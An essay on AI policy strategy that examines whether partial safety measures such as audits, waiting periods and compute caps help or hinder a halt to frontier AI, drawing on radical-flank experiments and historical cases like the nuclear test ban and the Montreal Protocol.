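Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that we should not make AI safer. They treat it as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

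The first premise is the most doubtful. Failure is practically certain in the end if the yearly chance of it stays constant, but it need not be if that chance keeps falling. If the chance starts at 10% a year and falls at a continuous rate of 30% a year, the chance of ever failing is 1 − e^(−0.1/0.3), or about 28%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people, which limits how reliable it can become. But if the chance falls to 0.1% a year and stays there, the eventual failure takes another 1,000 years on average, so its certainty is a poor reason to prefer a failure soon.

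If failure is not certain, a safety measure can be worthwhile even if it would make a failure worse. A measure that triples the expected damage from a failure still helps if it cuts the chance of failure by more than two-thirds.

The second premise is also limited. Cappelen and colleagues concede that falling from twice a fatal height is no worse for the climber than falling from the fatal height itself, though they think AI could do worse things than kill everyone. People who expect the first serious failure to kill everyone have little to gain from making it happen sooner.

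The third premise holds for only some measures. Suppose AI doubles in power every year and has a 20% yearly chance of failing. The average time to failure is five years, by which point AI is 32 times as powerful. Safeguards that halve the chance of failure extend the average to ten years, and AI is then 1,024 times as powerful. But if a compute cap also slows the doubling time to two years, AI is only 32 times as powerful after ten years. The argument therefore supports combining safeguards with pacing. It supports a halt at least as well, and Cappelen and colleagues themselves list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among its possible consequences.

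They also judge each choice by the first failure, when they should judge it by the total harm. An early, small failure helps only if people then stop or become much more careful. The attack on Hugging Face is the nearest thing to a test of this, although it did far too little damage to count as a failure by their definition. It led to calls for a slowdown and helped prompt promises of audits, but the companies kept training more powerful models.

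Cappelen and colleagues are at least right that if AI seems safe, it may attract more funding and become dangerous sooner. Audits and tests carry more of this risk than caps and waiting periods do, because investors and customers want to see that a model has passed these checks.

### Whether small measures lead to larger ones

Supporters of partial measures often agree that the measures are too small, and value them partly as preparation. Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A. A later law would be quicker to write and easier to enforce if companies had already tested their compute accounts. Leicht expects that American politicians will soon want to slow AI, with or without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a good method by then, he thinks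 they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a lab or two.

SB 27 is some evidence for this. The AI Futures Project described the bill's two main mechanisms in August, Anthropic began trying one of them in November, and the bill followed in December. But the bill has not passed, and members of the project advised one of its co-sponsors, so it might have been written without Anthropic's experiment. The accord is mixed evidence. Under its text, lawmakers may eventually turn its measures into law, but Trump presents it as a reason for companies to police themselves.

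Better evidence should arrive in 2027. The reply would gain support if the new auditors published findings that embarrassed the companies paying them and those companies changed their plans in response. It would also gain support if Anthropic lengthened its wait towards 60 days, or if California used the companies' own disclosure systems to start SB 27's verification before October 2028. The strongest support would be a regulator enforcing a compute cap with logs that companies had first kept voluntarily. Companies citing their voluntary audits when lobbying to weaken the bill would count against the reply.

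## Whether asking for the maximum helps or hurts smaller measures

Some campaigners work on audits, waiting periods and compute caps, while others keep demanding a halt. In the comparison of campaigns, which used invented numbers, the maximal campaign did better only if f, the chance that it still yields the partial measure when it fails, exceeded about 0.39.

Sociologists call the part of a movement that wants more than the rest, or acts more aggressively, its radical flank. A radical flank could help moderates by making them look sensible in comparison. PauseAI says its advocacy helps moderate technical and policy initiatives look more "reasonable". But a radical flank could also discredit moderates. *tlevin's Shortform*, an online discussion of AI policy, argues that busy policymakers judge proposals by signs of credibility, so an extreme demand can hurt the credibility of everyone associated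 with it. On this view, small successes are better because they are hard to reverse and make the next request smaller.

### Experiments on radical flanks

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both ideas in two online experiments, one on the animal rights movement with about 1,100 people and one on the climate movement with about 1,650. Participants first read about a group whose aims and methods the researchers varied separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It either held peaceful marches or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group and rated it.

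| Average support for the moderate climate group | Other group is peaceful | Other group is destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Other group wants a 15-year phase-out | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| Other group wants an end within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Destructive methods raised support for the moderates by 3.8 points on average, a small effect of about 0.14 standard deviations. The effect was the same size in the animal rights experiment. Extreme aims had no reliable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, but they reduced support for the group that held them. Average support for the animal rights group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals for food rather than improve farms.

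Most campaigners for a halt to AI combine an extreme aim with peaceful methods, such as petitions, open letters and lawful protests. For that combination, the experiments support neither PauseAI's claim nor tlevin's worry.

The experiments may also exaggerate how much a destructive flank helps moderates. Simpson and colleagues point out that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes the contrast easier to see. Nobody tried to persuade participants that the groups were really the same, as a political opponent would.

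A British study avoided some of these problems by following a real campaign. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) examined how this affected support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. According to an earlier write-up by Social Change Lab, the research group behind the survey, 1,415 people answered questions both before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more also tended to warm more to the moderate group.

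Support for climate policies also rose, but as far as the researchers could tell, the protests didn't cause the increase. The COP27 climate summit, which began the same week, probably did. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were, if anything, slightly less likely to move towards supporting climate policies, though this could easily be chance. There were also weak signs of polarisation, with sceptics becoming a little more sceptical. A moderate organisation can therefore gain supporters without its policies gaining any, and f depends on support for the policies.

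The study also had no control group. Someone who followed the news closely that week would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change, and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth because of the climate news. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth specifically, and not with support for climate policies. That is a fair point, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

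Other experiments have mostly found that radicals reduce support for themselves, but the findings on the rest of their movement are mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found that a radical flank increased support for moderates in a dispute about sustainable food at a British university (485 participants). In an American anti-fracking campaign (455 participants), a radical flank lowered support for the radicals and had no other effect. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which disruptive protests alienated people from the protesters but did not measurably reduce support for climate action. In six earlier experiments by Willer, Feinberg and another colleague, extreme protests made people identify less with the cause itself, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

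### What is known about AI

No one seems to have tested whether seeing a demand for an AI halt changes people's support for audits or compute caps. The nearest studies compare messages. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* summarises a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. On an index of how willing people were to act after reading about each kind of harm from AI, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, likewise concludes that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement.

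These results suggest that a campaign for a halt will struggle to recruit people if it leads with the risk of extinction. They don't show that such a campaign would make anyone less willing to support audits, and some evidence suggests it wouldn't. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 British and American participants, which the same essay cites, stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about more immediate harms.

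In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either a ban or no rules at all. A future survey could test the flank effect cheaply by omitting the ban option for half the respondents. Lower support for safety measures in that half would be some evidence for PauseAI's claim.

Any effect on the general public is probably small so far, because few people have noticed the radical flank. After Just Stop Oil's protests, 92% of British adults said they had heard of the group. By contrast, PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people.

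Violence could change this quickly. In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the attack led to questions about the two campaign groups in its title, and journalists were asking about a connection within days. Simpson and colleagues left that situation out, so the experimental finding that a violent flank makes peaceful campaigners look better may not apply here.

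Legislators matter more than the public for most partial measures, but none of the experiments tested them. tlevin regularly hears people in Washington mention "bombing datacenters", a reference to Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Sometimes it seems to make a milder idea sound more reasonable, and sometimes people cite it as a reason not to listen to those who worry about AI. Often they take it as a sign that such people are socially clumsy or don't understand how politics works. Another participant in the discussion asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings with advocates. They disliked visitors who explained things badly or didn't understand which committee had to approve what, and none complained about radical ideas.

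Both reports are anecdotes, and they are easy to reconcile. tlevin replies that the more radical a proposal is, the better an advocate has to explain it, and that radical proposals usually need more complicated procedures. Calling for a halt with only a slogan might do a lot of harm to the people asking for audits, even though an expert who can say exactly which agency would run the halt may do them none.

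"Defund the Police" is the usual cautionary example about slogans. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* describes how some activists adopted it in 2020, hoping to make moderate police reforms look centrist. Republicans then linked it to Democrats who had never supported it, and the moderate reforms suffered by association. The essay advises distrusting such stories, because anyone can explain a shift in opinion afterwards. The episode still shows how opponents can create the association between radicals and moderates.

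**How much harm would be too much.** Suppose moderates are campaigning for a partial measure and have a 60% chance of getting it. A second group then starts campaigning for a halt, which has a 10% chance of success. Using the earlier risk values and assuming no harmful versions, the second campaign does more good than harm as long as the moderates still have at least a 39% chance if the halt fails. It could therefore lower their chance by up to 21 points and still be worthwhile. If the halt has only a 1% chance, the moderates must keep a chance of about 58%, so a loss of more than about two points would make the second campaign harmful.

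The dispute about radical flanks therefore matters most to people who think a halt has almost no chance. This reasoning also assumes that the people campaigning for a halt would otherwise have done nothing. If they could have helped the moderates instead, their campaign has to achieve more than that help would have.

A maximal demand can also lead opponents to accept a smaller measure because they fear the larger one. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recounts how California passed its privacy law within a week to keep a stricter version off the ballot. Voters strengthened the law two years later, and about twenty states have copied it. The national data-centre moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is similar. It would stop construction until Congress passed other legislation, giving the industry a strong reason to want that legislation, as Transformer's *AI populism's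 safety problem* explains.

The Californian threat worked because the stricter version could have passed. An indefinite worldwide halt is not yet a believable threat. State limits on data centres are more believable, since New York has already imposed one. They might be a better bargaining tool for safety rules, even though they do little for safety themselves.

Campaigners who build political pressure for a maximal demand may not control the policy that results. One commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, who supports such campaigns, passes on a worry from a group chat that AI companies might set up a sham regulator that bans everyone else's research and exempts their own as "alignment" work. PauseAI organisers reply that a precise written demand and well-informed members would make this harder. But a director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half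 the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. That gives some support to Leicht's claim that safety advocates would be the weaker partners in a coalition for a pause.

### Five campaigns that asked for everything

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in October 1958. They could not agree on how to check for underground tests, because seismographs could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy, recounts the dispute in *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the Test Ban* (1981). By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept three. That August the three countries gave up on banning underground tests and signed a treaty against testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where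 each side could detect violations without visiting the other.

They could have had a similar treaty sooner. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, but Khrushchev rejected it. The powers observed an informal moratorium until 1961, then carried out the heaviest atmospheric testing in history, including a Soviet bomb of about 50 megatons. A partial treaty in 1959 might have prevented much of the fallout from those tests, if the Soviet Union had kept to it.

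People were safer from fallout after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth fell within a few years. But the arms race continued, with testing underground, and more than two-thirds of all nuclear tests took place after the treaty. Its preamble promised further talks on a complete ban, yet governments did not adopt one until 1996, and that treaty has never entered into force. The historian Paul Boyer argued in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) that public concern about nuclear weapons faded after 1963, partly because the treaty made the danger seem smaller. The treaty dealt with what had frightened people most, and campaigners then found it much harder to win further limits.

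In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against cloning human beings to produce children. Almost every government agreed with that aim. The United States, Costa Rica, the Vatican and others wanted the treaty also to ban cloning embryos for medical research, which countries such as Britain allowed. Neither side would accept the other's text. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question. In March 2005, instead of a treaty, the Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity", by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

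The supporters of a total ban on human cloning got the wording they wanted but no treaty, not even on the part that everyone wanted to ban. The lack of a treaty probably did little harm. PauseAI notes that about 60 countries have banned human cloning fully or partly, and that there has been no verified case of a cloned human. Cloning a person would be dangerous for the child and hard to profit from, so national laws were enough. If cloning had been as profitable as AI, the missing treaty could have mattered a great deal.

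The American workplace safety law of 1970 told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to set limits on toxic substances so strict that, as far as feasible, no worker would suffer material harm over a working life. In *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988), John Mendeloff argued that this strictness left most workers worse protected. Each strict limit was expensive for industry, so companies fought it and OSHA had to spend years gathering evidence, which meant it set very few. In 1971 the agency had adopted about 400 existing limits, many of them already out of date, and it has never replaced most of them. Mendeloff wanted less strict limits on far more substances.

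An invented example shows why he could be right. Suppose a strict limit removes 90% of the harm from a chemical but takes five years to establish, while a looser one removes 60% and takes one year. In ten years, a regulator could set two strict limits, removing 1.8 chemicals' worth of harm, or ten looser ones, removing 6.

OSHA tried something like this in 1989, when it updated the limits for 428 substances in a single rule. Industry groups sued, arguing that some limits were too strict, and the main union federation sued, arguing that some were too weak. In 1992 a federal court threw out the whole rule because OSHA had not justified each limit separately. This partly supports Mendeloff, since the demanding standard of proof defeated the rule, but it also shows that moderate limits can attract lawsuits. Hostile administrations and a small staff also slowed OSHA, so strictness probably explains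 only part of the shortage.

Campaigners had wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines since 1992. In May 1996, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to a partial ban, which allowed detectable mines but required those laid outside marked areas to self-destruct. The Geneva talks worked by consensus, so the military powers least willing to accept restrictions could limit the agreement. Campaigners rejected the result as inadequate, and that October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing government to sign a complete ban a year later. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and other changes, but the other governments refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the ban without the United States, Russia or China.

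People who held out for a total ban on landmines did better than those who settled for less, at least in the countries that signed the treaty. Those countries have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's own research project, recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. Money for clearing mines and the end of several wars also contributed to the fall, and casualties have since risen with new wars. The gain is also less secure than it looked, because in 2025 five countries that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

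Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Environmental groups wanted to phase them out completely. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) how the United States argued for cuts of up to 95% while the European Community wanted little more than a cap on production. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to a 50% cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century.

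The Montreal Protocol's original cuts would not have saved the ozone layer. But the treaty required regular scientific reviews and let its members tighten the cuts on listed chemicals by a vote that bound everyone, without a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. World production of ozone-depleting substances has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

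### Why the cases turned out differently

These cases can't show how often maximal campaigns succeed. All five became important enough for governments to negotiate or legislate, and maximal campaigns that were ignored left historians much less to study. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* makes a similar complaint about political strategy in general, that people draw lessons from the successes they remember. Each outcome also had several causes. The cases are more useful for showing how a maximal demand can help or block a partial measure once both are under discussion.

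| Case | Who could block a partial measure | How anyone could tighten it later | What outsiders could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Either superpower | Only with a new treaty | Some of the gain, since France and China kept testing in the air |
| Cloning | Supporters of a total ban, and their opponents | There was no treaty to tighten | Very little so far |
| Workplace limits | Anyone who could persuade a court | One substance at a time | Nothing inside the United States |
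| Landmines | Nobody, once talks had left Geneva | The ban was already total | Little in countries that kept to the ban |
| Ozone | Any large producer | By a vote that bound all members | A lot, but the treaty restricted trade with them |

The test ban and the Montreal Protocol were both partial measures, and the negotiators of each promised to go further. Only the Montreal Protocol came with a practical way to do it. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. It also helped the ozone negotiators that chemical companies could sell substitutes. Ending underground tests offered weapons laboratories no similar business.

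Demanding the maximum does the most damage when the people demanding it can block smaller measures. At the United Nations, supporters of a total cloning ban had enough votes to stop a narrower treaty but not enough to pass their own. The environmental groups that wanted to eliminate CFCs could not block a weaker agreement, so governments could accept a 50% cut and the groups could keep asking for more. Conversely, in the landmine negotiations, those who wanted less held the veto, and campaigners got around it by moving the negotiations to another forum.

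The landmine campaigners didn't need the United States to join, because a field in Mozambique is safer without mines even if the American army uses them in Korea. But a country that gave up CFCs gained very little if others made more of them, so the ozone treaty needed nearly every country to join. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

### What carries over to AI

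The American campaigners who want a halt can't block smaller measures. PauseAI, for example, can't stop California from passing SB 27, so a failure like the one over cloning is unlikely in domestic politics for now. It would become more likely if safety advocates won over enough legislators to decide close votes and those legislators refused anything less than a halt. Anyone who expects to reach that point should decide in advance which partial measures to support.

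The danger is greater between governments, because the United States and China could each block an agreement. If either insisted on total verification, the talks could repeat the test ban argument over whether to allow seven inspections or three. Judging by the test ban, negotiators may do better to look early for the part of the problem that each side can check by itself, and settle for adequate verification there. For AI, this might be a limit on very large data centres, which satellites can see. But after governments banned the tests they could detect, they kept testing underground, and AI developers might likewise move from large visible training runs to research with existing models.

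The effect of a demanding standard of proof depends on what the law allows while the proof is missing. American employers could keep using a chemical until OSHA proved its case, so a demanding standard favoured the employers. A law that required proof of safety before anyone trained a frontier model would have the opposite effect, because regulatory delay would stop development. If legislators instead made an agency prove beyond doubt that a model was dangerous, they could repeat OSHA's result, with very strict rules for a few models and none for the rest.

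The landmine strategy would work badly for AI. A ban on frontier AI signed by 122 countries without the United States and China would leave out the countries that build nearly all the frontier models. Such a ban could still restrict them if the signatories included the Netherlands and Taiwan, which could refuse to supply lithography machines and advanced chips. But both depend heavily on American support, so they would be unlikely to join against American wishes. Stigma might still have some effect, as it probably did on American use of mines, but countries would be giving up something far more valuable than landmines.

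The Montreal Protocol is the most attractive model for AI, and campaigners can copy the feature that mattered, which was that its limits could be tightened after regular technical reviews. SB 27 does not yet specify the size of its compute cap. The final version could start with a cap that companies would accept if it let a regulator lower the cap after such reviews. If every reduction needed a new law, the initial cap might last for years. The White House Accord has no comparable provision, since its signatories have promised only to keep internal controls and hire auditors.

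Even good mechanisms need political support to survive. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists the transparency regime in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the tangible results of quiet work inside government. tlevin used the order as a main example of a small success to build on, because later governments could expand the office and legal authority it created. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The government's AI safety institute survived under a new name, so its staff and skills proved harder to reverse than the order itself.

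AI also differs from ozone depletion in how much a late correction can repair. In 2018, data from monitoring stations showed that somebody was making a banned CFC again, and scientists traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery, and the violation delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. A secret project that built a dangerous AI system might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

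Nine years passed between governments' agreement to cut CFCs by 50% and the date by which rich countries had to stop making them, but some forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI research to be fully automated in 2027. tlevin accepts that if there is no time to build on small successes, it would be better to take "a 2% shot" at a policy that would work. With the earlier invented numbers, a 2% chance of a halt lowers expected risk by 0.5 percentage points. A partial measure with a 60% chance of passing lowers it more if the measure would remove at least 0.9 points. On the earlier estimates, a rule requiring a 14-day wait would fall slightly short of that, but one requiring 60 to 90 days would be worth at least three times as much as the shot at a halt, even if nobody ever tightened it.
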